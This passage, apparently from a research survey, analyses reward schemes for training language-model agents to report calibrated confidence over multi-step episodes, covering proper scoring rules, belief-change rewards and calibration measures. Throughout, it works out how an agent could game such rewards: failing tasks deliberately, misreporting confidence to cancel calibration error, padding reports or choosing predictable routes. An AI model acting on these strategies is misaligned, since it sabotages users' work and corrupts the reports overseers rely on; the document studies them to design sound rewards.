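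Even careful evaluators can break the premise about weights. In their experiments, Raghu and colleagues made the weights sum to one within each episode, whatever its length, and they note that the theorem then applies separately to each length. But an agent doesn't know at the start how long its episode will be. Suppose that half of all episodes succeed after three steps and the other half fail after nine. The default schedule gives the first report a weight of 2/(n + 1), which is 1/2 in the successes and 1/5 in the failures. The first report with the highest expected score is then

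(0.5 × 1/2) / (0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1/5) ≈ 0.71,

although the correct report is 0.5. Giving step t the same weight in every episode removes this distortion. Longer episodes then contain more scores, which matters if the agent can choose when to stop.

The theorem assumes a fixed policy, which limits what it implies for training. Raghu and colleagues recommend the score for training a separate confidence predictor, or a correction applied to an agent's reports, while the agent's behaviour stays the same. They advise against using it alone as a reward for the agent, because an agent that changes its behaviour also changes which histories occur. As with a single answer, the agent could also improve its score by failing deliberately. In the repair example, an agent that breaks the software and reports 0 each time scores 0, while an honest attempt scores −0.20.

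### Episodes that end too early

Most benchmarks limit the number of steps, so some episodes stop before anyone knows whether the agent would have succeeded. Leaving them out biases the sample towards easier tasks. For these episodes, Raghu and colleagues replace the missing outcome with its probability. Let s be the chance that the agent would have succeeded if it had continued from the stopping point. Each report r then scores

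s·S(r, 1) + (1 − s)·S(r, 0).

This is the average score over all the ways the episode could have continued, so it leaves the expected score of every report unchanged. Correct reports are still the only ones with the best expected score, at least for the steps the agent reached. The correction requires that the stop give no information about the outcome beyond what is in the history. A limit set in advance normally meets this condition. Raghu and colleagues exclude episodes that a monitor stops because they look likely to fail, and episodes that end because the agent produced malformed output.

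The value of s is often unknown, and a common shortcut is to count unfinished episodes as failures, which sets s to 0. The best report is then the probability that the agent succeeds before the limit. If an agent has a 60% chance of eventual success, including a 15% chance of succeeding after the limit, the best report under this shortcut is 45%. That number is arguably more useful to a user who will impose the same limit, but it is too low for one who will let the agent continue.

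Raghu and colleagues tested how much the shortcut matters by resuming episodes of HotpotQA, a question-answering task, that had reached the seven-step limit. They continued each episode up to ten times and kept the 87 with enough usable continuations. The average chance of success was 24%. About two thirds of the episodes never succeeded, but 23% succeeded in more than half of their continuations. With recalibrated reports, which were mostly below one half, the shortcut gave an average log score of −0.47, while the exact correction gave −0.57. With the model's original reports, which were much higher, the shortcut's score was too low, at −1.93 against −1.29.

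They also applied the shortcut to WebShop, a simulated shopping task. Of 500 episodes, 192 ended in malformed output, 163 finished and 145 reached the 30-step limit. Finished episodes took about ten steps on average, but the model's average confidence was almost the same in finished and unfinished episodes, so it did little to predict which ones would reach the limit.

Including the unfinished episodes raised the average log score from −0.82 to −0.66, although the reports had not improved. After recalibration the reports averaged 0.38, and a report of 0.38 scores about −0.48 when the evaluator counts the episode as a failure. That is better than the average score for finished episodes, so adding such episodes raises the mean. For another confidence measure, which averaged 0.70, the same change lowered the score by 2.07. Comparing scores between studies therefore means little unless both treat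 unfinished episodes the same way.

### What simpler measures miss

Raghu and colleagues compared the score with simpler measures on Tau2-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The agent, Gemma 4 31B, succeeded in 44% of 201 completed episodes, but most of its confidence reports were 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. A fitted curve changed those values to 0.33, 0.34 and 0.47. AUROC fell only from 0.62 to 0.61 because the order of the reports stayed nearly the same. The average log score rose from −6.35 to −0.679.

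The size of this improvement depends heavily on the log score. Raghu and colleagues clipped reports at 0.999999, so a report of 1.00 scored −13.8 whenever the task failed, and a different clipping point would have changed the total. The Brier version rose from −0.543 to −0.243. Always reporting the base rate scored −0.687 on the log version and −0.247 on the Brier version, so even the recalibrated reports were barely more informative than the base rate.

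Other evaluations summarize each episode's reports as a single number and score that number. Trajectory ECE computes calibration error on it, so, like ordinary ECE, it can be zero for a constant report. If a proper score is used instead, it is proper for the summary but not for the individual reports. For example, if the summary is the last report, the earlier ones can take any value without changing the score.

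Scoring the average or minimum of an agent's reports can penalise correct reports. In an example from Raghu and colleagues, the correct report is 0.5 at the first step and then either 0.7 or 0.3, with equal probability. The average of the two correct reports is 0.6 or 0.4, which is 0.1 away from the latest probability. If the agent instead reports 0.9 in place of 0.7, or 0.1 in place of 0.3, the average equals the latest probability and the expected Brier score improves by 0.01. With the minimum, the agent does better to report 1 at the first step, so that the minimum is always its second report. This improves the expected score by 0.04 when the second probability is 0.7 and changes nothing when it is 0.3.

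### Rewards for a change in belief

Scoring every report against the outcome doesn't show which step made the difference. It is tempting to reward each step for how much it improved the forecast:

S(rₜ, Y) − S(rₜ₋₁, Y).

Market scoring rules pay traders in this way. In the repair example, moving from 0.5 to a correct 0.8 after finding a likely cause earns 0.21 if the patch works and −0.39 if it doesn't, which averages to 0.09. Over a whole episode, however, the intermediate scores cancel. With three reports and a starting forecast r₀, the total is

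[S(r₁, Y) − S(r₀, Y)] + [S(r₂, Y) − S(r₁, Y)] + [S(r₃, Y) − S(r₂, Y)] = S(r₃, Y) − S(r₀, Y).

This sum telescopes, so r₁ and r₂ have no effect on the total, and a model that maximises it has a reason to make only the last report honest. The total is still proper for the sequence, but no longer strictly proper. The trainer must also set r₀, for example at the base rate. If the model chose r₀, it would gain by making that report as inaccurate as possible, because the score for r₀ is subtracted from the total.

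A discount factor d between 0 and 1 changes this. It multiplies the reward at step t by dᵗ⁻¹, so that later rewards count for less. The score S(rₜ, Y) still appears twice, with a plus sign at step t and a minus sign at step t + 1, but the two no longer cancel:

dᵗ⁻¹ − dᵗ = dᵗ⁻¹(1 − d).

The last report has no later payment to subtract it, so it keeps its full weight of dⁿ⁻¹. The discounted total is therefore

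(1 − d)·[S(r₁, Y) + d·S(r₂, Y) + … + dⁿ⁻²·S(rₙ₋₁, Y)] + dⁿ⁻¹·S(rₙ, Y) − S(r₀, Y).

Apart from the starting term, which the model can't change, this is a Trajectory Proper Score with positive weights. If the number of steps is fixed and the other premises hold, honest reporting is again the only optimal strategy.

The incentive can be very weak, though. With three reports and d = 0.9, the weights are 0.10, 0.09 and 0.81. With d = 0.99, they are about 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, so overstating the first report by 0.1 worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0001, compared with 0.005 under the default weights of the Trajectory Proper Score. If the purpose is to train every report, adding the scores directly gives a much stronger signal.

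Besides discounting, training can avoid the cancellation by crediting each report only with its own reward. The previous report is already fixed when the model makes the next one, so an honest report has the highest expected reward at every step. However, a step then gets no credit for improvements that appear later. *TRACE* (2026) describes a web search that only finds some links, where the correct answer becomes more likely once the agent opens one. Its method therefore also credits a step with changes over several later steps.

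### What belief-change rewards have achieved

Researchers have mainly used belief-change rewards to teach agents to gather information. These methods measure belief as the probability the model assigns to the words of the correct answer, without asking the agent to state its confidence. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models to play Twenty Questions using a method called ΔBelief-RL. After each question and reply, they measured the probability bₜ that the model gave to the secret word. When bₜ rose, the model received a reward proportional to ln bₜ − ln bₜ₋₁, in addition to a reward for winning.

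The belief in the secret word should rise on average, even for a perfectly rational player. This is consistent with the martingale property because the trainer knows the secret word and tracks only the belief in that word. Unmodified rewards add up to ln bₙ − ln b₀, and *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026) proves a similar result for a related reward. In ΔBelief-RL, Auzina and colleagues replaced negative changes with zero, so the rewards can add up to more. For example, if the belief goes from 0.1 to 0.4, back to 0.1 and up to 0.4 again, its log rises by ln 4 overall, but the model earns twice that. They found that this change made training more stable, and separate penalties for repeated questions and long games discourage the model from going back and forth.

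On 433 new secret words, the 4-billion-parameter model won 33.7% of its games, compared with 24.4% for a model trained only on the final outcome and 13.3% before reinforcement learning. The corresponding figures for the 1.7-billion-parameter model were 24.8%, 16.5% and 10.0%. The much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 won 14.4%. Without further training, the 4-billion-parameter model also beat its outcome-only counterpart by 28.5 percentage points at solving murder mysteries and by 11 points on a customer-service task.

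*CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) used a similar reward for an agent that reads documents before answering HotpotQA questions. The belief comes from a frozen copy of the original model, so the agent can raise it only by reading more useful documents. Training raised the agent's F1 score, which measures the overlap between its answers and the correct ones, from 0.252 to 0.518. With outcome rewards alone, F1 reached 0.430 and then fell to zero as every output became malformed. All attempts in a group then received the same penalty, so GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from.

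This is weaker evidence for belief-change rewards than the Twenty Questions results. Dou ran each method once and compared only two attempts at a time, which makes identical rewards much more likely. Dou also suggests any reward that varied between attempts might have prevented the collapse. Exact matches with the correct answer fell from 24% to 15% over the second half of training, while F1 rose.

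Both methods train the agent's choice of what to ask or read, and neither Auzina and colleagues nor Dou tested whether the agents could state calibrated confidence. Both credit each turn with its own change in belief. This would also suit stated reports, but replacing negative rewards with zero would not. Suppose the previous report was 0.5, the model still believes 0.5, and the reward is the improvement in Brier score. Repeating 0.5 earns nothing. Reporting 1 earns 0.25 if the task succeeds and should lose 0.75 if it fails. If that loss is replaced with zero, reporting 1 earns 0.125 on average, so the model gets more reward by claiming certainty.

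## One reward for acting and for reporting

The theorem for repeated reports assumes the agent's behaviour is fixed, but each reinforcement learning update can change what the agent does as well as what it reports. If a single total reward covers both, the agent can improve its forecasting scores without forecasting any better. It can do so by making the outcome easier to forecast, and the easiest outcome to forecast is a failure that the agent causes itself.

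### When deliberate failure earns more

Suppose success earns a reward of L and the agent's reports earn Brier scores whose weights add up to W. For simplicity, suppose also that the agent learns nothing along the way, so the chance of success stays at p until the end. The calculation below is an original, unpublished extension of the single-answer algebra.

An honest agent reports p at every step and expects

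Lp − Wp(1 − p) = p·[L − W(1 − p)].

An agent that makes sure it fails, and reports 0 every time, earns exactly 0. Deliberate failure earns more whenever the bracket is negative, which means whenever

p < 1 − L/W.

With L = 1 and reports of weight 1, the break-even point rises quickly with the number of reports:

| Reports | Failure earns more below | Honest reward at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | 0.64 |
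| 2 | 50% | 0.48 |
| 5 | 80% | 0 |
| 10 | 90% | −0.80 |
| 50 | 98% | −7.20 |

The first row is RLCR. The second row has the same break-even point as the doubled Brier term. With that term, Tan and colleagues' model lost more than half of its correct answers on hard questions. With ten reports, an agent that would succeed 80% of the time earns more by failing every time.

Learning along the way reduces the penalty, but not always enough for the honest agent to outscore the saboteur. In the repair example, the three correct reports lose 0.25, 0.16 and 0.13 on average. If each report has a weight of 1, the honest agent's expected reward is 0.5 − 0.54 = −0.04, slightly less than the saboteur's.

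The problem disappears if W is no greater than L. Take any set of reports r₁ to rₙ. With those reports, success pays more than failure by

L − [w₁(1 − 2r₁) + … + wₙ(1 − 2rₙ)].

Each term 1 − 2r is at most 1, so the difference is at least L − W. When W ≤ L, the reward for success is therefore never lower than the reward for failure, whatever the agent has already reported and however its beliefs change. The condition W ≤ L is Damani and colleagues' condition for a single answer, applied to the sum of all the reports.

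The safe weights can be very small. If an agent may take up to fifty steps and L is 1, equal weights can't exceed 0.02. Overstating one report by 0.1 then lowers the expected reward by only 0.0002.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), which trains agents that use tools, goes further and cuts the Brier weight to a third of the correctness reward. At equal weights, correct and wrong answers earn the same reward when the stated confidence is 0, which the paper calls the "safe failure" loophole. An honest agent with any chance of success still does better by trying, but the advantage is tiny on hard tasks. When the chance of success is 0.1, an honest attempt earns 0.01 on average with equal weights and 0.07 with the smaller Brier weight.

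The same conflict arises when companies pay people for forecasts. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, give the example that an in-house prediction market on a product's release may reward sabotage. They characterise the proper scoring rules that avoid this, and show that with n forecasters a safe mechanism can cost on the order of n times as much as an unsafe one. In training, rewards are numbers rather than money, so the ratio of W to L matters much more than the expense.

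*Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) studied software workers who contribute information to a forecast of when they will finish a task. Under a squared-error score, a worker who forecast five days and finished in three would score best by withholding the work for two more days. The paper's solution keeps the score proper for the forecast and adds a penalty for time taken, large enough that finishing sooner gives a higher score whatever the forecast was. This penalty serves the same purpose as a sufficiently large L.

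### Paying by the report

Adding a constant to the score doesn't change the incentives for a single report, but in an episode of variable length it rewards or penalizes every extra step, depending on whether the constant is positive or negative.

The Brier score is zero or negative, so each report made under uncertainty lowers the agent's expected reward. Suppose that an agent would succeed with probability 0.6 if it finished now, and that one more round of work would raise this to 0.7 without revealing anything about the result. With L = 1 and reports of weight 1, finishing now requires one more report and gives an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36. The extra round requires two reports and gives 0.7 − 0.42 = 0.28, so the agent stops early and gives up ten percentage points of success probability. With weights of 0.1, it would do the extra work.

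In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) found this kind of haste in an agent that receives an explicit penalty for every question it asks a simulated patient. Training on the final result minus these penalties often raised the average reward while the agent asked fewer questions and committed too soon. In one high-risk case of abdominal pain, the optimal policy gathered four findings before emergency treatment, but the trained agent committed after one. Extra reward for questions that reduced uncertainty improved the diagnostic results in three training runs, although only two of the held-out cases were high-risk. A Brier penalty is milder than this per-question penalty because it shrinks as the agent becomes more certain.

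Positive scores have the opposite effect. Hathidara adds 1 to the Brier score, so every report earns between 0 and 1. If a trainer summed such scores over an episode, an agent that knew its finished solution was correct could earn 1 for each step it waited before submitting it, and ten idle steps would earn ten times the task reward. Bacon and colleagues prove a related result for a worker who can divide a task into parts and forecast each one. With a non-negative score from their family, the worker always gains by forecasting independent parts separately, even though finishing one part gives no information about the next.

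*SeekJudge* (2026), a reward method for agents that operate computers, averages the scores for individual steps so that a longer attempt gets no extra reward for its length. Averaging the scores for confidence reports creates two new problems.

One is padding. Suppose an agent honestly reports 0.5 and then learns enough to predict the outcome with certainty. Its first report scores −0.25 and each later report scores 0. Adding nine uninformative reports therefore raises its average score from −0.25 to −0.025. Bacon and colleagues note that workers could do this by submitting many forecasts just before they finish.

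The other problem is the distortion from making weights sum to one within each episode. A weight may safely depend on what has happened by the time of the report, but not on the episode's final length. With the earlier mix of three-step successes and nine-step failures, averaging raises the best first report from 0.5 to 0.75. Raghu and colleagues evaluated fixed policies, so the distortion only biased their measurements. An agent in training can also influence the weights by choosing when to stop.

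Bacon and colleagues considered two other schemes for repeated forecasts but left the problem open. Requiring forecasts at fixed intervals can reward a worker for slowing down to fit in another forecast. Averaging over time can reward slow work on the parts that are easiest to predict.

### The pull towards predictable work

Keeping W at or below L rules out deliberate failure, but it doesn't make the agent choose the route most likely to succeed. In RLCR, the answer most likely to be correct also has the highest expected reward, because an honest report on a single answer earns p² on average, where p is the probability that the answer is correct. In a longer task, the total reward also depends on how soon the agent learns the outcome.

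In this example, L = 1 and there are ten reports of weight 0.1, so W = L. One route succeeds 65% of the time, and its result is uncertain until the end. Its expected reward is 0.65 − 0.2275 = 0.4225. A second route succeeds only 45% of the time, but its first step determines the result. Only the first report is penalised, so the expected reward is 0.45 − 0.1 × 0.2475, or about 0.425. An agent that maximises the total reward therefore takes the second route, even though it succeeds 20 percentage points less often.

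This loss is limited when the weights are fixed in advance, because the honest agent's expected penalty on any route then lies between 0 and W/4. The agent will therefore give up at most W/(4L) in success probability for a more predictable route, which is 25 percentage points at W = L and 2.5 at W = L/10. The same limit applies to what the agent might lose by stopping early. Small fixed weights therefore limit both losses, but they give only a weak incentive for honesty.

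An agent free to pick its work would likewise favour tasks that it is nearly sure to complete. If W is more than 2L, it would also prefer a hopeless task to one with a 50% chance of success. Bacon and colleagues raise the concern that teams might choose tasks for their predictability under an IBM scheme that scored software staff and their managers on such forecasts. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes a related conflict, in which an adviser rewarded for accuracy gains by steering the decision-maker towards more predictable actions.

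### Crediting each report with its own score

All these distortions come from letting an action earn credit for the scores of reports. A trainer doesn't have to do that. Reinforcement learning assigns each part of an output an advantage, a number that determines how strongly the update makes that part more or less likely. The trainer can use different advantages for reports and actions:

- **Report at step t:** S(rₜ, Y) − bₜ
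- **Action at step t:** L·Y − b′ₜ

Here bₜ and b′ₜ are baselines, typically averages over other attempts, which reduce noise. Given the history, the report can affect only its own score, so reporting the correct probability is best. Forecast scores don't count towards the action's reward, so the best action is the one most likely to lead to success, and W no longer matters. In the example with ten reports and an 80% chance of success, the summed reward favoured sabotage by 0.8, while the separate advantages count against it by 0.8.

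This departs from maximising total reward, which would credit every output with all the reward that follows it. It makes the reporter myopic, meaning that each report is trained only on its own score. It also removes a useful incentive, because the agent no longer gets credit for running a test merely to sharpen its later forecasts. An engineer who wants early warning of failures might value such a test even if it doesn't help to fix the software.

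Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, tried the separation on single answers. Their method, DCPO, updates the reasoning and answer using only correctness, and the stated confidence using only a calibration reward. With DCPO, Qwen3-8B reached an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128 across five sets of mathematics problems. Without the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258.

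RLCR, which doesn't separate the two, had an ECE of 0.139 in the same comparison but an accuracy of only 56.5%, so the separation seems to have helped accuracy more than calibration. It can't be credited with making the reports honest, because DCPO scores confidence by absolute error, which isn't a proper scoring rule. The target is a weighted average of the attempt's own result and its group's success rate. With equal weights and a true success rate of 70%, the target is 0.85 after a success and 0.35 after a failure. A model that can't predict the result then minimizes its expected error by reporting 0.85 rather than 0.7.

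### What can still leak

Many agents write an action and a confidence in one output, and the simplest training code gives the whole output one advantage, so the action gets credit for the confidence report. SeekJudge shares an advantage most widely, across every step of an attempt. If its marks were confidence scores, every action in the attempt would get credit for every report.

Hathidara's online method credits each output with the result of its attempt plus the score of its own report, each compared with a group average. The action therefore still gets credit for one forecast, but only the one written straight after it. When the Brier weight and task reward are both 1, each step resembles a single RLCR answer, and the best action is still the one most likely to succeed. The limit W ≤ L now applies to each report separately, so it no longer tightens as episodes get longer. The report also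 gets credit for the task's result, which adds noise but no bias as long as the report can't affect that result.

A group average has a smaller flaw as a baseline. If it covers every step in the group, it includes the scores of later reports from the attempt that the trainer is judging. An action that makes those reports score well raises the average and so slightly lowers its own advantage. With six attempts of equal length, each attempt contributes a sixth of its own baseline. Averaging over only the other five attempts avoids this.

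Even with separate advantages, the same weights produce actions and reports, so an update meant for one can change the other. Ma and colleagues show that, in an overconfident model that is more confident when it is correct, the update that most directly improves accuracy conflicts with the one that improves calibration. Such side effects can damage an agent's work, but per-step training doesn't favor the ones that make outcomes more predictable. A later stage might, if it compares whole models by their average scores.

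### Whether myopic training stays myopic

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether learners trained only on their present score would still learn to make their future inputs easier. In one test, the learner forecasts two random numbers that average zero. Forecasting above 0.5 for one number is a poor forecast now, but it makes the other number easier to predict at the next step. In the other test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its immediate reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. A learner that maximizes only its present score should forecast zero in the first test and defect in the second.

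With ordinary training, the learners almost always favoured their present score over future gains. Krueger and colleagues also tried population-based training, which runs many learners at once and repeatedly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. The learners then often sacrificed their present score for future gains, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Each update still optimised only the present score, but selection favoured learners that had improved their own circumstances. A different outer loop, which adjusted the agent to maximise its total reward over several steps, had the same effect.

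Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the higher estimate, failed without any outer loop. Even with all future rewards discounted to zero, it mostly cooperated in three of five runs. Because it tends to repeat its last move, its estimate for cooperation came mainly from rounds that followed cooperation, when rewards were higher. The estimate therefore credited the current move with a benefit that came from the previous one.

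These tests support crediting each report separately, at least for policy-gradient methods such as GRPO, since the plain policy-gradient learner passed. They also point to a weakness outside the update, in how models are selected. Developers often choose among training settings or saved versions of a model by average performance, and a version that steers its episodes towards predictable outcomes would look better calibrated. Choosing once among a few versions is much weaker selection than population-based training. Comparing the versions' reports on the same recorded histories would remove the advantage.

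Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this by rotating the learners through copies of the environment, so that a different learner got the benefit of each sacrifice. This brought the behaviour close to its ordinary level in both tests, but it didn't work in a simulated news service, where recommendations changed readers' interests and determined which readers stayed. In that simulation, population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner and changed the readership faster. At equal accuracy, it changed the readership more than ordinary training did only when the learners were right more than 60% of the time, so a weak model passing such a test is little evidence that a stronger one would.

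## Rewarding low calibration error over a sequence

The sound rewards so far give each report a proper score, and good calibration is a by-product. Another option is to reward calibration directly. The agent forecasts the result of every test it runs, and at the end of the episode the trainer computes the ECE, the average gap between stated confidence and observed frequency, and gives a higher reward for a lower ECE. Honest reporting is no longer the best strategy under this reward, even if the reports influence nothing and the agent does nothing except report.

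### Thirty questions

Suppose an agent reports the probability that the answer is yes for each of 30 yes-or-no questions. Fair coin flips decide the first ten answers, the next ten are certain to be no, and the last ten are certain to be yes. The agent knows this, and it sees each answer before the next question. Its honest reports are 0.5 for the first ten questions, 0 for the next ten and 1 for the last ten.

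Now suppose seven of the ten flips come up yes. The reports of 0.5 have an observed frequency of 0.7, a gap of 0.2. They make up a third of all reports and the others have no gap, so the ECE is 0.2/3, or about 0.067.

The agent can still bring this to zero. If it reports 0.5 on four of the certain noes, it will have made fourteen reports of 0.5, and seven of those questions will have had the answer yes. Each of the four false reports costs 0.25 in Brier score, for a total of 1.0. The table also shows an agent that reports 0.5 on everything:

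| After seven yeses in ten flips | Honest | 0.5 on four certain noes | 0.5 on all 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.067 | 0 | 0.067 |
| Total Brier score (higher is better) | −2.5 | −3.5 | −7.5 |

With this trick, the agent can finish with an ECE of 0 however the flips come out, while an honest agent averages 0.041. After too many yeses it misreports some of the noes, and vice versa. It never needs more than ten false reports. On average it makes about 2.5, which worsens its total Brier score by 0.6.

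A sum of proper scores gives the agent no such opportunity, because later reports can't change the scores of earlier ones. ECE pools all the reports of 0.5 and measures one gap for the whole pool, so a later error can cancel an earlier one. Crediting each report separately removed the distortions from a shared reward for acting and reporting, but it doesn't prevent this. After seven yeses, each report of 0.5 when the answer is certain to be no lowers the ECE by 0.017 immediately, so even a myopic agent would report 0.5. An engineer who relies on the reports then sees 50% for something the agent knows will not happen.

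### Truthful, complete and sound measures

A calibration measure takes a list of reports and outcomes and returns an error, where lower is better. Researchers ask for three properties:

- **Truthfulness.** An agent that knows the probability of each outcome, given what has happened so far, gets the lowest expected error by reporting it.
- **Completeness.** If the reports are calibrated, the expected error approaches zero as the number of questions grows.
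- **Soundness.** If the reports are miscalibrated, the expected error stays above some positive level however many questions there are.

A measure that always returns zero is truthful and complete but useless. Mean squared error, the Brier score with its sign reversed, is truthful and sound but not complete. As *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out, it doesn't usually reach zero under perfect calibration, and for honest forecasts of coin flips it stays at 0.25. ECE is complete and sound if the agent must choose from a fixed set of reports, such as whole percentages, but the example of the 30 questions shows that it isn't truthful.

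In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) introduced truthfulness as a requirement and checked existing measures against it. All of them were far from truthful except proper scoring rules, which aren't complete. The test case was similar to the 30 questions, but the flips, noes and yeses came in repeating groups of three, so the agent could correct each flip immediately. A strategic agent's total error stays at zero, while an honest agent's grows with the square root of the number of questions, so the honest agent's average error per question shrinks slowly. In the version with three blocks, an honest agent's expected ECE is 0.041 with 30 questions, 0.013 with 300 and 0.004 with 3,000.

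An agent can also use this trick when no question has a certain answer. Haghtalab and colleagues proved a similar result for smooth calibration error, which pools nearby reports gradually instead of sorting them into bins. Whenever the outcomes are independent and no probability is close to 0 or 1, some dishonest strategy has a far lower total error than honest reporting once there are enough questions.

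Their remedy was subsampled smooth calibration error (SSCE), which includes each question with probability one half, computes the smooth calibration error of the resulting sample, and averages the error over all possible samples. False reports that cancel an imbalance in the full record don't cancel it in most samples. After seven yeses in the 30-question example, the four false reports lower the total smooth calibration error from 2 to 0, but the SSCE only from 1.07 to 0.73.

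Haghtalab and colleagues proved that an honest agent's expected SSCE is never more than a constant multiple of the lowest achievable. This limits the gain from dishonesty but doesn't remove it, as the fall of about 30% in the example shows. In *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, Qiao and Zhao (2025) proved a similar guarantee for independent outcomes, using a measure that also limits how much people can lose by acting on the reports. They found that no complete measure that limits this loss can be exactly truthful.

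### Exact truthfulness when the outcomes arrive together

Exact truthfulness is possible in the batch setting, where the agent makes all its reports before it sees any outcome and the outcomes are independent. Evaluations of single answers and trajectory ECE usually fit this setting, since the agent doesn't see the results of one episode during another.

The agent can't correct past errors in this setting, but it can still gain by pooling, which means giving the same report on questions with different probabilities. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, give an example in which the true probabilities are spread between 1/3 and 2/3 and no two are equal. An honest agent then never gives the same report twice, so the observed frequency for each report is 0 or 1, and the ECE is at least 1/3 even though every report is the true probability. An agent that always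 reports 0.5 has an ECE close to zero if there are many questions. Sorting reports into bins reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because each bin has fewer reports than one large pool and is therefore noisier.

Their solution is the averaged two-bin calibration error. It splits the reports at a randomly chosen boundary, adds up report minus outcome on each side, squares the two totals and adds them. It then averages over all boundaries and divides by the square of the number of questions. To see why it is truthful, take any group of questions with reports r, true probabilities p and outcomes y. Because the outcomes are independent,

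E[(Σ(r − y))²] = (Σ(r − p))² + Σp(1 − p).

The first term on the right is never negative and is zero for honest reports. The second doesn't depend on the reports, and its sum over the groups is the same however the reports divide the questions. The agent therefore gains nothing by moving questions between groups. The usual binned version divides each group's squared total by the group's size, which lowers the penalty on large groups and so rewards pooling.

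In the 30-question example, reporting 0.5 throughout still ties with honest reporting, because there are as many certain noes as certain yeses. When the questions are a random sample, honest reporting is the only optimal policy.

The proof fails if the agent sees outcomes as it goes, because it can then choose a question's group based on earlier results. In the 30-question sequence, an honest agent has an expected two-bin error of 2.5/900, or about 0.003, while the agent that corrects its record gets zero. Hartline and colleagues left open whether some other measure could be exactly truthful for sequences.

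### Why no measure is exactly truthful for sequences

Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, proved that none can be, if it is also complete and sound. The result holds even when the outcomes are independent. (Dewasurendra independently proved related results, under a stronger definition of truthfulness that covers dependent outcomes.)

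The simplest case is a measure that ignores the order of the questions. Suppose that n fair coin flips are followed by n certain yeses. With probability 2⁻ⁿ, every flip comes up no. An honest agent's record then has n reports of 0.5, all followed by a no, and n reports of 1, all followed by a yes, which looks badly miscalibrated. If the agent instead keeps reporting 0.5 on the certain yeses, its record has 2n reports of 0.5, half of them followed by a yes, which looks perfectly calibrated. For large n, a complete and sound measure must give the second record a lower error. An agent that is honest except after this rare run of flips therefore has a lower expected error than one that is always honest.

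A measure could try to avoid this by taking the order of the questions into account. The general proof covers that case by comparing two ways of generating records at random:

1. In the calibrated version, every report is 0.5 and the answer is yes half the time. In the miscalibrated version, the answers are the same, but the report is 1 whenever the answer is yes and 0.5 whenever it is no.
2. With enough questions, a complete and sound measure gives the calibrated version a lower expected error.
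3. Change the calibrated version into the miscalibrated one, one position at a time. Since the expected error is higher at the end, at least one of these changes must raise it.
4. That change affects only the report on a question whose answer is yes, which goes from 0.5 to 1. So there is some particular history after which 0.5 has a lower expected error than 1 on a certain yes.
5. Build a sequence of questions in which this history can occur and the next answer is a certain yes. An agent that misreports only at that point does better than an honest one.

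This proof guarantees only a tiny gain, because the agent must wait for one particular history. For 30 questions, the guaranteed gain is about 10⁻¹⁰ times the difference in expected error between the two versions. Replacing the coin flip with a less likely event gives a stronger result for long sequences. As the number of questions grows, the largest possible gain from misreporting shrinks more slowly than at any fixed exponential rate.

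Gokul and colleagues also show that an exactly truthful measure can't be both complete and sound. If every question has a 75% chance of a yes, then under such a measure an agent that always reports 50% can have at most three times the expected error of an agent that always reports 75%. So if the honest agent's error approaches zero, the other agent's must as well. Mean squared error stays well within this limit, at 0.25 for the agent that reports 50% and 0.19 for the one that reports 75%.

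### How a threshold and a squared-error term help

A calibration measure can avoid the impossibility by giving up a very small amount of truthfulness. Gokul and colleagues start with an ordinary measure such as smooth calibration error, subtract an allowance for chance, and count anything below the allowance as zero. Honest reports then nearly always have an error of zero, so there is almost nothing to gain by misreporting.

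In the 30-question example, an allowance of 0.1 covers every result from two to eight yeses among the flips, which is 98% of cases. The honest agent's expected error drops from 0.041 to 0.0008, so misreporting could gain at most 0.0008 on average. But when the error is within the allowance, the agent has no reason to be honest. For example, after seven yeses, the honest record and the corrected one both have an error of zero.

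Adding a small multiple of the mean squared error breaks this tie. The four false reports raise the mean squared error by 1.0/30, or 0.033, so any positive weight on that term makes honest reporting better after seven yeses. A small weight is enough only because of the allowance. If the trainer added the term to plain ECE, each false report on a certain question would lower the ECE by 1/60 and raise the mean squared error by only 1/120, so a weight below 2 would still reward false reports.

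The squared-error term also sets a minimum that no strategy can avoid, since even perfect reports on uncertain questions have some squared error. The possible gain is therefore small relative to the total as well as in absolute terms. With T questions and a number α between 0 and 1/2, Gokul and colleagues set both the allowance and the weight to T^(−α). For large T, an honest agent's expected error is then at most

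1 + exp(−T^(1−2α)/64)

times the lowest achievable, where Haghtalab and colleagues had an unspecified constant.

This guarantee is of limited use for evaluating language models, because the allowance is large at realistic sample sizes. With α = 1/4, it is still 0.1 at 10,000 questions, large enough to hide the difference between an ECE of 0.03, which RLCR reached on HotpotQA, and one of 0.09. An α closer to 1/2 makes the allowance smaller but weakens the guarantee.

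For training, a simpler solution is to drop the calibration term and use the squared error alone. The weight on the squared error has to shrink only because the measure must be complete, so that readers can interpret zero as perfect calibration, and a reward doesn't need that property. Without the calibration term, the reward is again the sum of Brier scores, and honest reports are the unique best strategy as long as the sum's other premises hold.

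### Diagnosis, reward and checkpoint selection

These results are about incentives, so they matter most when something is optimising calibration error. A model trained on a proper score gains nothing by shifting its reported confidence to correct its past record, so its ECE on new questions is still informative. Turtel and colleagues used ECE this way to compare models trained with five proper scoring rules. Training with the log score gave the lowest ECE, but training with the Brier score gave the best Brier score and AUROC.

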